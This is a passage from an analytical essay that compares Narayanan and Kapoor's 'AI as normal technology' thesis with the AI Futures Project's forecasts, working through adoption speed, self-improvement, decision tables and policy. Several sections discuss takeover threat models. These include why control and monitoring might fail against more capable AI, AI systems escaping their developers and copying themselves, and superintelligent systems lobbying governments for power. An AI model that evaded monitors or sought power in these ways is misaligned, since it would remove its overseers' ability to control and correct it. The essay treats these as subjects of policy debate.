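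The strength of this reply depends on how much cheaper early action would be. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million today and $10 million once a crisis is close, and the chance of a crisis is 50%. Acting today avoids an expected later cost of $5 million if the precaution turns out to be the right one, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 20%. General preparations, such as training government experts or protecting whistleblowers, could easily pass this test, but a detailed rule about how to build future AI systems might not. Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend the general preparations, so the two sides disagree less about acting early than the exchange suggests.

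The example of antibiotics is more troubling for Narayanan and Kapoor. Doctors who prescribed too many failed to prepare for resistant bacteria and also helped to create a problem that nobody could reverse later. Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could have the same effect.

### A hedge or a bet

The first three groups of measures partly hedge against the future the forecast leaves out. If an AI company were close to a fast takeoff, the public might learn of it through a whistleblower or a transparency rule. Better protection for power grids and hospitals would make them harder for a misaligned system to attack. But these measures mostly reveal a danger or reduce its effects, and none gives a government the power to stop a company from running a dangerous system on its own computers.

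The fourth group fails the robustness test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it might make a superintelligence harder to control, so it could do harm if they were wrong. In the decision table, it moves a government from shared measures towards open resilience, which was the best policy only when the probability of a fast takeoff was low. The people recommending it are therefore relying on a low probability, although they also believe that nobody can justify such an estimate.

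Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nonproliferation fails the same test, because it would make the normal future worse, and that governments have to choose some policy. Restrictions can also be hard to undo. The United States eventually abandoned its attempts to restrict encryption software, but the surveillance that expanded after terrorists began using dynamite lasted longer. They fear that controls on AI would permanently expand government power over what people may build and publish.

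The risk of releasing open models depends on how far they trail the best closed ones. If the AI Futures Project is right that companies will reach dangerous capabilities long before open models do, releasing an open model today adds little to the danger. If the gap is only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, nonproliferation gains little time, which is their main argument against restrictions. But a short gap is also a reason to worry about openness, because an open version of a dangerous system would arrive soon after the first one.

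Their advice to be ready to change course suits some measures in the fourth group much better than others. A government can merge its regulators or withdraw special access it gave to defenders, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out, chips that have left the country. A cautious government could start with reversible measures and allow open releases only after testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly supports openness where people can manage the risks, paired with investment in society's defences.

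Changing course would also require an alternative policy that a government could carry out. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor announced plans to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system, which would detect when agents become capable enough to transform parts of the economy. After such a warning, a government that wanted to stop a company would need legal powers, inspectors and tests, many of which the essay classes as nonproliferation. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that governments cannot create standards and tests for AI at the last minute. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models, banned worldwide access to Mythos less than two weeks later, and lifted the ban by the end of the month. To be ready to change course, a government would have to prepare some of these powers in advance and then leave them unused. Narayanan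 and Kapoor neither recommend this in their programme nor rule it out.

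## Summer 2025: the charge that the thesis leaves out the dangerous scenarios

The AI Futures Project objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's policies mainly because it doesn't believe their forecast. It began its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in July 2025, two days after X's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and finished it in August. The reply uses "we" throughout, but *ai is not normal technology* credits it to Scott Alexander, a blogger and doctor who also helped write "AI 2027".

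Its central claim is that self-improving AI would make the essay's judgements about what AI cannot do "moot". This is a claim about how long those judgements will last. Today's AI may be unable to run a law firm for exactly the reasons the essay gives, while a successor designed by AI might not have the same weaknesses. If the loop begins within 2 to 10 years, as the group expects, a list of current limits will soon be out of date. But the claim assumes that none of the limits would stop the loop itself, or keep its results harmless. The reply therefore attacks four reasons for expecting limits: slow adoption, speed limits on learning, a ceiling near human ability, and human control. (Its objections about speculative risk and about waiting concern policy.)

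### Cautious hospitals and incautious users

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption came from institutions that use software to predict crime, child abuse or sepsis. The AI Futures Project calls this evidence a relic of the 2010s. At that time, a hospital that wanted AI had to hold meetings, buy a specialised model, connect it to its computers and train its staff, whereas a doctor today only has to type a question into a chatbot. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It concludes that the most aggressive users will set the speed of adoption.

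These figures show that professionals will adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, but they are weaker evidence that professionals let it make decisions. A doctor who asks AI whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems still chooses the treatment, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about systems that make consequential decisions.

The group also doubts that hours of use, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised, measure how much a technology matters. In April 2025 several news outlets suspected that the Trump administration had used AI to set its tariffs, because four popular models recommended the same odd formula. The government denied it, and the suspicion remains unproven. If it was right, one session with a chatbot affected world trade while taking up almost no working time.

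In a footnote, the group mentions a study that found AI made programmers less productive, and argues that if AI spreads this fast even when it slows people down, they will adopt useful AI even faster. That may be true of adoption, but a tool that most programmers use and that doesn't yet help them is also a good example of the gap Narayanan and Kapoor describe between adoption and economic effect.

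Grok is better evidence against a different premise, that systems which take instructions too literally will fail early tests before anyone relies on them. Its developers told it to avoid political correctness and apparently didn't check how it would interpret this. X took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a chatbot's insults are a low-stakes failure, the kind they expect. But their argument also requires companies to become more careful as the stakes rise, and X's quick restoration of Grok gives some reason to doubt that companies will.

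### Three adopters are enough

The AI Futures Project raises the objection most relevant to this charge. It says that most of its case for the importance of AI depends on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and militaries. In its account, the laboratories use AI to automate their own research, which produces superintelligence. They then use the superintelligence to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut regulations. Politicians and their staff come to depend on AI for advice, and armed forces buy it because they fear falling behind. All of this could happen even if hospitals, banks and law firms took 20 years to adopt AI.

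The average adoption time is therefore the wrong measure. If nine sectors take 20 years to adopt a new kind of AI and the tenth takes a month, the average is 18 years, but a danger that needs only the tenth sector can begin after a month. Slow diffusion lowers P(C|F) only for harms that depend on the slow sectors.

Diffusion still matters despite this objection, because two of the three adopters are outside the laboratories. A government that refused to rely on AI, or a military that kept it away from weapons and command, could still stop the scenario from unfolding. The group's evidence that they won't is suggestive. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI "daily or several times a week". The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025, over a year earlier than in the "AI 2027" scenario. But using AI to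 draft emails doesn't give it any authority, and a contract doesn't show what the military will let the system do.

The objection also limits what we can learn from watching the economy. In Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), a debate with Kokotajlo, Narayanan predicted that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025. Kokotajlo said he expected the same. In his scenario, the rapid changes of 2027 happen inside AI companies, and the economy is transformed only in 2028. Suppose someone considers the two forecasts equally likely, and thinks the economy has a 95% chance of looking ordinary in 2027 if Narayanan is right and a 90% chance if Kokotajlo is right. Seeing an ordinary economy that year should raise their confidence in Narayanan's forecast from 50% to only about 51%.

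### Military AI and the race

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay and conclude that arms races are not a great worry. The AI Futures Project appreciates that they admit the exclusion, but thinks that leaving out military AI removes the main driver of such races. The group expects that most opponents of regulation who say the United States has to compete with China would, if pressed, say they mean military competition.

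The most advanced American AI comes from companies like OpenAI and Google, not from arms manufacturers. A government that wants the best AI for its army therefore has a reason not to slow those companies down, even where it would otherwise want to regulate them. This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their conclusions about civilian AI depend on military AI, which they left out.

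In the Bankless debate, Narayanan answered that talk of a race helps create one. Countries have always feared each other's weapons, and he hoped diplomacy could contain that fear, as it often has before. Kokotajlo said that if he came to regret "AI 2027" on his deathbed, it would probably be because the scenario had become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He published it anyway because he thought the companies were already aiming for this future and would use the threat of China to ask for fewer rules whether or not he wrote about it.

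### Whether AI can learn from less data

Automating research inside a laboratory is dangerous only if it produces much more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world experience to slow AI's progress, as it did with self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. The roads are as dangerous for teenagers as for computers, so the difference is probably that people learn more from each hour. The group argues that this limit on speed therefore "reduces to an assumption" that AI will never learn as efficiently as people do, or at least never more efficiently, and it sees no reason to assume that.

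In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra suggested that practice on video games might reduce the number of real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. If a company can collect 5,000 useful examples a day, it would need five and a half years to collect 10 million but only two days to collect 10,000.

But "reduces to" is too strong. Better learning cuts the number of experiences an AI needs, but each one still takes just as long. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, even if the AI needs only one trial where people would need ten. The AI would also still need permission to experiment on people. On social knowledge, the group replies that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that a good enough learner might learn a great deal from them. Those conversations could teach it a lot about how people talk and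 think, but probably much less about what a new tax would do.

A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles raised another doubt in the comments under the AI Futures Project's reply. To turn right, a rider has to push the handlebars briefly to the left. Students do this without instruction, and are often sceptical when told about it. The reader suggested that evolution had already supplied most of the skill, perhaps through the reflexes that keep us balanced on two feet. If so, teenagers who learn to drive in 20 hours aren't true beginners, because they are building on abilities that evolved over millions of years. AI would need a substitute for that inheritance, which raises the question of transfer that Cotra and Narayanan discussed, namely whether training on text, code and simulations can supply one.

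These limits matter least for AI research itself. The AI Futures Project calls the speed of AI research its "key point of disagreement" with the essay and complains that the essay treats it as a minor issue. In its own answer, which is also brief, it agrees that researchers might all focus on the same ideas, but says that measurements by the research group Epoch show the field advancing very quickly.

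### Where the ceiling of ability lies

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to the best possible performance at tasks such as forecasting elections. The AI Futures Project accepts that every task has some limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. The best forecaster in a city is usually better than the best in a village, and methods improve as well. It says that an observer would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at the individual "superforecasters" identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. It argues that putting the limit at today's best performers is probably the same mistake.

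The argument shows that past guesses about the limit were too low, but not how much room is left. In a footnote, the group concedes that the limit for forecasting could be anywhere, "including exactly where we are now". The reader who taught motorcycling pointed out that each generation of runners beats the last by a smaller margin, as we would expect of people approaching a limit. He thought the group should instead show that AI improves in a different way, for example because there is far more room to add computing power than to add muscle.

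Kokotajlo offered a better test in the Bankless debate, based on how human ability is distributed in each field. If the best performers cluster together, they may be near a limit. If a few are far ahead, it would be a strange coincidence for the limit to lie just above the best person so far. He thought research had a long tail of this kind and plumbing perhaps didn't. As an example from industry, he estimated that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing. Narayanan replied that a brilliant surgeon speeds up only one part of a hospital, and the slowest part then determines the pace. Both can be right, since a field may have no nearby limit on skill and still have a bottleneck elsewhere.

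Kokotajlo also argued that his case doesn't need AI to be far above people. By his definition, a superintelligence is at least slightly better than the best humans at every relevant task, including acting independently. Narayanan asked why being slightly better would speed anything up dramatically. The answer was numbers and speed. Kokotajlo compared such AI to a million aliens, each a little more capable than the best humans, whose population doubles every six months. He said they would outnumber humanity in a few years. (At that rate it would take 13 doublings, or six and a half years.)

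Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI was slightly better than the best human researchers. One of their methods was to ask researchers how much they would slow down with less computing power. AI that works 30 times as fast as people, on the same computers, has only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of its own working time. The net speedup would be 10 times if that shortage slowed the AI by a factor of 3, and 25 times if it slowed the AI by a factor of 1.2. The result therefore depends heavily on how researchers imagine working under conditions none of them has experienced. The team combined this method with others and lowered the total to be cautious, but Kokotajlo called it a "hasty back of the envelope calculation".

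Later in the debate, Narayanan repeated his view that most tasks are unlike chess, where machines win by computing more, but he conceded that AI research is an exception because it is "a purely computational problem". He said this in passing, and it is hard to reconcile with the essay's doubts about the speed of AI research. But if he meant it, his argument about ceilings does not apply to AI research, the task that AI most needs to be good at for the scenario to happen.

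### Control when the adversary is more capable

The AI Futures Project supports auditing, monitoring and other methods of control while AI is close to human ability. In the better ending of its own scenario, a mediocre system of control helps people survive long enough to find something better. The group doubts that such methods would work against AI more capable than its overseers, and illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens. In the joke, a good password is enough against any attacker except Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which no defense can stop.

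The argument behind the joke is that ordinary computer security assumes defenders know which of their tools they can trust, attackers spend limited effort on any one target, and the legal system stays in place whatever the attackers do. A hostile superintelligence could make each of these assumptions false. Intelligence agencies already can't rely on some of them, so they care a great deal about the loyalty of their staff. The equivalent of staff loyalty for AI is alignment, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too brittle to be the main defence.

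The comparison weakens the thesis less than it seems to, because the danger from Mossad depends partly on its money, agents, weapons and state protection, and not only on how clever its people are. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to deny AI such resources. Their proposal is again hard to apply in the laboratory, where an AI system that does research would have large amounts of computing power and some influence over its successor.

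In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo agreed that a good system of checks was possible in principle but predicted that companies in a race wouldn't invest enough in it. Narayanan said it didn't matter much what AI companies did, because hospitals, law firms and other users would develop their own controls. Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, and a startup now sells insurance against such mistakes. Liability of this kind makes businesses careful, but it doesn't protect anyone from a system that does its damage before a hospital or airline has bought it.

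### Agreement that progress is continuous

Both camps expect AI to improve without jumps. The AI Futures Project's growth curves are steep but continuous. Kokotajlo said in the Bankless debate that the milestones in "AI 2027", such as an automated coder and then an automated researcher, summarise continuous progress, with no "sharp bright lines" between them.

The two sides disagree about how fast AI progress will become, which affects how much safety its continuity provides. Narayanan relies on that continuity for early warnings. Suppose testers notice a dangerous ability at an eighth of the level needed to do serious harm, so three doublings remain. A government then has three years to act if the ability doubles every year, but only three months if it doubles every month. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the government has 21 months but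 may believe it has 36.

Smooth growth also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can see the weaker versions of a danger. If these appear inside a company that keeps its best models to itself, the change may seem sudden to the public even though the company's staff saw it happen gradually.

### What would change the debaters' minds

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already appeared together in November 2024 on an Undark podcast, *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). The two camps debated at least three more times in 2025, and the debates are more useful than the written exchange for identifying which evidence would matter.

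Narayanan gave the most specific answers because Cotra kept asking him. They discussed a working personal assistant, AI companies that let AI lead teams, and the observations in this table.

| Observation | Narayanan's response |
|---|---|
| An agent reliable enough for shopping or wedding planning, even if too slow and expensive to sell | "Super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long |
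| A real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client | The most convincing kind of experiment on whether AI needs real-world learning |

| Attackers gaining an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity as AI improves | Would suggest a level of capability at which to consider applying the brakes |
| A trial in which AI talks random high-school students through making smallpox | Could justify some kind of pause, if open models were well behind the best closed ones |

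The first two would weaken his forecast, and the last two his opposition to restrictions. He hoped that regular testing would reveal the smallpox danger earlier, and he would rather control the materials than the models. Still, he is willing to pause under some conditions, which puts him closer to his critics than the essay does.

Cotra was less clear about what observation would change her mind. She said the world would be much safer if AI needed enormous amounts of data for each job, because harms would first appear in small forms and people could learn from them. So evidence that AI does need that much data should reassure her. She and Narayanan agreed that AI companies should reveal how they use AI internally, which would help settle whether the change she fears is under way. That is probably the most valuable agreement in the conversation, because the economic statistics can't settle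 that question.

Kokotajlo said in the Bankless debate that he could imagine the current wave of progress petering out, leaving many useful applications of language models but no automated AI research. He didn't expect this, though he had moved his estimate from 2027 to 2028. He would be much more optimistic with another 15 years before superintelligence, because research on control and alignment would have time to mature. Narayanan conceded that if superintelligence did arrive in 2027, his timelines would be "massively wrong", and that if capabilities sped up without control research speeding up too, "then we're in a bad place".

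They also said when they would give up. Kokotajlo would probably retire once companies had an army of superintelligences and were using it to lobby the government, which happens around March 2028 in his scenario. Narayanan would retire earlier, once national policy was directed towards racing to build human-level AI, even though he expects catastrophe to be manageable.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster and another author of "AI 2027", debated Kapoor on 6 May 2025 at an event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The fullest account is by dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Lifland granted that Kapoor's forecast was plausible but thought rapid progress much more likely. Kapoor expected people to keep jobs checking AI's work, but Lifland thought those jobs would last only until AI was better at checking too. They agreed that governments should require more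 transparency about what models can do and prepare for shocks such as sudden job losses. The account does not mention either man saying what evidence would change his mind.

### The critics' own conditions

Critics say Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance holds only under certain conditions, but the critics' alarm also depends on conditions. AI has to become good enough to automate AI research, that automation has to produce a large jump in capability, and the capability has to turn into power over people who don't want to give up their own.

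For the first two conditions, the AI Futures Project mostly refers readers elsewhere. Its Timelines Forecast is supposed to show why the loop will begin so soon, and its Takeoff Forecast why the jump will be large. The group says that the strongest response it can offer is its "entire corpus". The reply itself consists mainly of arguments against obstacles. Even if nobody has a good reason to put the ceiling at the human level, it doesn't follow that AI will soon go far beyond it. The forecasts themselves also rest partly on continuing recent trends. In a passage that dkalish quotes, "AI 2027" says that its predictions for the years before the intelligence explosion rely heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" for computing power, algorithms and test scores. It adds that uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, which is when the explosion is due.

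Kokotajlo gave the best defence of the third condition in the Bankless debate. He accepted that capability and power are separable in principle, but expected them to go together for political rather than technological reasons. He predicted that companies with superintelligence would tell the government that China was about to use its own, and that the government would give them money, special economic zones and fewer rules. Anyone who advised caution would lose the argument. His precedents were the Second World War, when the United States cut regulations and converted car factories to build aircraft, and the colonial era, when local people often helped powerful newcomers.

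Narayanan thought voters could prevent this. More Americans are worried about AI than excited by it, and he expected a strong reaction against any alliance between the government and the technology companies. He said that handing AI control of resources was "a choice that we will not make", or at least one we didn't have to make. But being able to refuse is weak evidence that a society will. Kokotajlo's precedents are not strong either, because the wartime government kept control of its factories and put people in charge of them.

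Both forecasts depend on what people would do in a situation nobody has been in, and neither side has much evidence about it. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is more vulnerable because they have to show that the dangerous chain of events is very unlikely to reassure a government, while their critics can alarm one just by showing that it is likely enough to justify some precaution.

How likely that is depends on all three conditions. Suppose they are independent and the fast future in the decision table requires all of them. If each has a 60% chance, the fast future has a probability of about 22%, which is high enough to favour restriction. At 50% each, the probability is 12.5%, which favours shared measures, and at 30% each it is 2.7%, which favours open resilience. A critic who gives each condition a 45% chance would therefore still have a case for shared measures, at about 9%, but not for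 restriction. Someone only moderately more sceptical about each condition could accept the whole charge about what the thesis leaves out and still prefer Narayanan and Kapoor's policy.

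## September 2025: the reply that the thesis is a worldview

On 9 September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They published it in their newsletter, which they had just renamed AI as Normal Technology. They also said they were expanding their framework into a book. The guide briefly restates the thesis but doesn't go through the AI Futures Project's objections one by one. Narayanan and Kapoor say the two camps hold different worldviews. They think that Scott Alexander, who wrote the project's reply, mostly talked past them and that they would probably talk past him in turn.

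Narayanan and Kapoor still hold this position. *At a glance*, a 2026 index of their newsletter, lists the guide among their foundational essays.

### A long chain from capability to impact

The restated thesis is a causal claim that better AI affects society only after a long series of steps, in which companies build products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adjust. People can intervene at each step, so Narayanan and Kapoor would worry less about how fast capabilities improve and focus more on how people deploy them. They add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. Training a better model doesn't change a hospital's rules about who may prescribe drugs, even if the model trained itself.

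Narayanan and Kapoor consider this "a very weak claim", and say that many readers find it almost true by definition. In their view, anyone who accepts the causal picture accepts the thesis. Interest in their essay rose after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. They found this strange because they had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them.

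The guide also clarifies the original essay's ambiguous use of "deployment". To rebut the idea that people are adopting AI unusually fast, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which puts a new capability into a product people can use, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, how much and for what. They say deployment is now instantaneous, but also that risks arise when AI "is deployed". By their own definitions, then, the chain is long only for effects that need diffusion.

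### Why they declined a point-by-point reply

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values. These parts reinforce one another, which makes it hard to discuss any of them with someone who holds a different worldview.

Their quarrel over the word "superintelligence" is an example. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank intelligence on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same kind of argument to conclude that no machine could ever be larger than a person, since "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume. The group accepts that nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but says Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the claim that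 the comparison is meaningless, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that power matters more than intelligence. People might still control a machine much more intelligent than they are, as a pilot controls a much larger jumbo jet.

The two sides also read the same trends differently. The AI Futures Project had cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. They add that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. These figures are good evidence that having access to AI is different from relying on it. But they cover doctors and ordinary customers, while the AI Futures Project is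 mainly worried about how AI companies use their own models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the two sides talking past each other is Alexander's response to their prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. Alexander argued that evolution on the African savannah had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the idea that biology sets the limits of human ability, because people keep improving their tools, which now include AI. Their complaint about this passage is fair, but Alexander also discussed better tools and teams of forecasters, and they acknowledge that he didn't treat human performance as fixed. The two sides still disagree about whether computing power would give AI a decisive advantage over trained teams with simple tools. A forecasting contest could settle that without either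 side changing its worldview.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think communication is hopeless. Over the previous year they had taken part in 8 to 10 moderated conversations, which they found more productive than written rebuttals, and they were preparing a joint statement with the "AI 2027" team.

They were less willing to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, although the AI Futures Project had asked them to. They think such scenarios are meaningful only within the other camp's worldview, because human and political choices could lead to radically different futures. Their best evidence is a scenario of the years to 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They call it "eerily accurate" about the technology, but he later conceded that its predictions about social effects had mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

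This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about society in 2045. But the normal technology thesis is largely a forecast of social effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider harder to predict than capabilities. They could answer that they are predicting only how fast the effects will come. Even so, someone can estimate the chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2035 without knowing what society will look like in 2045.

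### Recursive self-improvement and a footnote

The AI Futures Project was surprised that the original essay said so little about recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit they should have been more explicit about it. They don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. In September 2025, they also thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving it.

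Building AI and deploying it have different bottlenecks. Chips and electricity limit what a company can build, but technical design affects how much of them it needs. If a system finds a way to train its successor with a tenth of the computing power, the same data centre can do ten times as much training. Laws, cautious customers and slow medical trials are more external, but they limit deployment and wouldn't prevent a company from creating a superintelligence.

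Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes use "superintelligence" to mean a system with great power. The answer is more convincing under that definition, because a system that nobody trusts with money, machines or authority would not qualify. But the other camp uses the word to describe a system's capability.

In a footnote to their answer, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The main text denies that this condition matters. These positions are consistent, because someone can expect the thesis to survive recursive self-improvement and still think it more likely to fail in that case. But anyone who believes both can't treat recursive self-improvement as irrelevant to whether the thesis is right, and somebody has to ask how likely it is.

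Suppose the thesis has a 2% chance of failing without recursive self-improvement and a 30% chance of failing with it, and that any failure leads to the fast future in the decision table. If recursive self-improvement has a 10% chance of happening, the fast future has a probability of 4.8%, and open resilience is the best policy. If the chance is 40%, the probability is 13.2%, and shared measures are better. The best policy changes at a chance of about 15%. In this example the thesis would probably hold even with recursive self-improvement, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, but a government would still need to know how likely recursive self-improvement was to choose a policy.

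### Whether "normal" is the wrong word

Some readers think "normal technology" is a misnomer. The phrase suggests smartphones or search engines, but Narayanan told Cotra that we are heading for a world where chief executives have to let AI make their decisions. AI that could run Apple would have to deal with a huge range of unfamiliar problems, much as people do. People would probably argue publicly about whether it was conscious or deserved legal rights. Even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison, because its machines mostly replaced muscle and repetitive work and left the thinking to people. *ai is not normal technology* similarly complains that Narayanan and Kapoor deny understating AI's impact but go on to "make arguments that explicitly understate its impact".

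One possible reply is that an executive could rely on many narrow systems, none of them much like a human mind. Narayanan and Kapoor don't insist on this. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it wouldn't have expressed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. By "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable, and they note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. They also say they expect larger effects on work than most economists who study the subject do.

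The objection shows that the thesis depends on AI spreading slowly and on people keeping control of it. The thesis can't depend on AI staying weak, because it allows AI to make most of a company's decisions. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a more striking case, in which AI systems escape from their developers and copy themselves. Narayanan said that people should assume every model can do this, and that safety shouldn't rely on its being difficult.

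This partly answers the AI Futures Project, which said that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed unintelligent and unagentic. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls can work on much more capable AI. But that would require controls good enough for a system able to run a company or escape from one, and experience with chatbots is weak evidence that people can build them.

The thesis also has a limit, and the changes it forecasts lead toward that limit. Narayanan would leave the question of companies run entirely by AI until they exist, when we can "think differently about AI safety". But there is little difference between such a company and one whose chief executive has to accept whatever AI decides. If the change took five years instead of the decades he expects, the framework could be right about every step and still stop being useful in 2030. The speed of capability progress,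 which Narayanan and Kapoor consider secondary, would affect how soon that happened.

### Whether a worldview needs a probability

The AI Futures Project complained that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular date. It guessed that they were thinking of 50 to 100 years, but wasn't sure whether they would accept 25 or 200. The political scientist Henry Farrell supplied a probability for them in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, where he says they think AI is "wildly unlikely to fundamentally transform the condition of humanity". Narayanan and Kapoor have never put it that strongly, but readers can easily mistake a worldview presented without probabilities for a confident forecast.

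Narayanan told Cotra that he prefers to avoid such numbers because forecasters concentrate on narrow questions, which have clear answers, and he would rather test whole worldviews. Researchers would list what each worldview leads us to expect, gather evidence on many of these points, and judge which worldview fits better. He said his claim about speed limits was too imprecise for a forecasting website but still testable.

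This is a reasonable way to compare large theories, but it would produce only a judgement that one worldview fits better, and a government would want to know how much better. The comparison also requires each worldview to imply predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough counts as evidence, the most common kind of AI news can't test the thesis. Data on diffusion and failures of control can test it, though a serious failure of control would do great harm as well as showing that the thesis was wrong.

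Narayanan and Kapoor's better defence is that the thesis is "as much a prescription as a prediction". Advice doesn't have a probability of being true. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking isn't predicting that the patient will stop, and isn't refuted if the patient carries on. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor can recommend that people keep control of AI without claiming that they certainly will. Publishing a high probability of failure could even do harm if companies or governments concluded that trying was pointless.

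But a doctor deciding how many beds a cancer ward needs has to estimate how many patients will keep smoking. Governments likewise have to plan for companies and other countries that ignore good advice about AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that people follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if they do and 10% if they don't. The total risk is then about 3.1%, and about 98% of it comes from the possibility that people ignore the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis partly as a prescription, so it is reassuring only to the extent that people follow it.

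The guide's wording makes this condition easy to miss. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. This phrase combines limits that already restrain AI with limits that ought to exist but will have no effect until somebody creates them.

### What a near-tautology can support

Narayanan and Kapoor's weak claim is that AI does no harm until somebody runs it. That is true however quickly AI improves, so it can't help a government tell whether the normal future or the fast one is coming. It therefore can't show on its own that governments should worry less about the speed of progress.

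They reach that conclusion partly through much stronger claims. In the guide, they say that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Neither statement is close to a tautology. They also report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries found the framework consistent with their own experience. That supports the account of slow adoption, but it is hardly evidence about how to control AI far more capable than anything those people have used.

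*On different worldviews*, a blog post by a reader who leans towards Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view "more like the null hypothesis" than a position. In statistics, a null hypothesis is the default that researchers keep until the evidence against it is strong enough. A default can guide policy, because governments have to apply some law to AI even if they have no theory about it, and existing law on fraud, negligence and dangerous products is a sensible place to start. Requiring evidence before making exceptions also protects people from expensive panics.

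How much evidence a decision needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even though most alarms are false, because ten minutes in the street is far less bad than staying in a fire. A default assumption of normality is enough to justify modest measures that would help in any future, but releasing a powerful open model that nobody can recall also requires good reasons to think the release is safe.

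### The other worldview, and the ground between them

The same questions apply to the superintelligence camp. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", so it also sees a clash of worldviews. *On different worldviews* describes the group's worldview as centred on AI. Its supporters study what models can do and whether they might deceive people, while Narayanan and Kapoor start from society and treat AI as one of many things that change it. People who start from AI may overlook the courts, banks and voters that could stop a dangerous system, and those who start from society may overlook what happens inside a laboratory.

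The AI Futures Project publishes dates and probabilities, which makes its mistakes easier to spot. But a forecaster who works out a probability within a worldview can easily forget to allow for the worldview being wrong. If a model of AI progress gives a 60% chance of superintelligence by some date, and there is an even chance that the model is wrong in a way that would reduce the figure to 5%, the overall probability is 32.5%.

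The superintelligence camp also has a near-tautology. AI that is better than people at everything, including gaining power, could by definition take power from them. But the camp needs separate evidence about whether anyone will build such a system, and how soon, just as Narayanan and Kapoor need separate evidence that people can control capable AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who looks for a middle ground between the two worldviews may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". But they also say that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, so that a person can consistently accept one set and doubt the other. For example, someone could consistently expect banks and hospitals to adopt AI slowly and doubt that anyone can control AI much more capable than people. That person could agree with most of the essay's economics and still share the AI Futures Project's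 main fear.

A government can also be unsure which worldview is right without trying to blend them. Suppose the fast future has a 1% chance if Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview is right and a 40% chance if the other is. A government that is 70% confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview should give the fast future a 12.7% chance, and at that probability shared measures are the better choice in the decision table. At 90% confidence the chance falls to 4.9%, and open resilience is better. The choice switches at about 87% confidence, so a government could be fairly sure that AI is a normal technology and still have good reason to prepare for the alternative.

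## November 2025: both sides agree where the thesis stops applying

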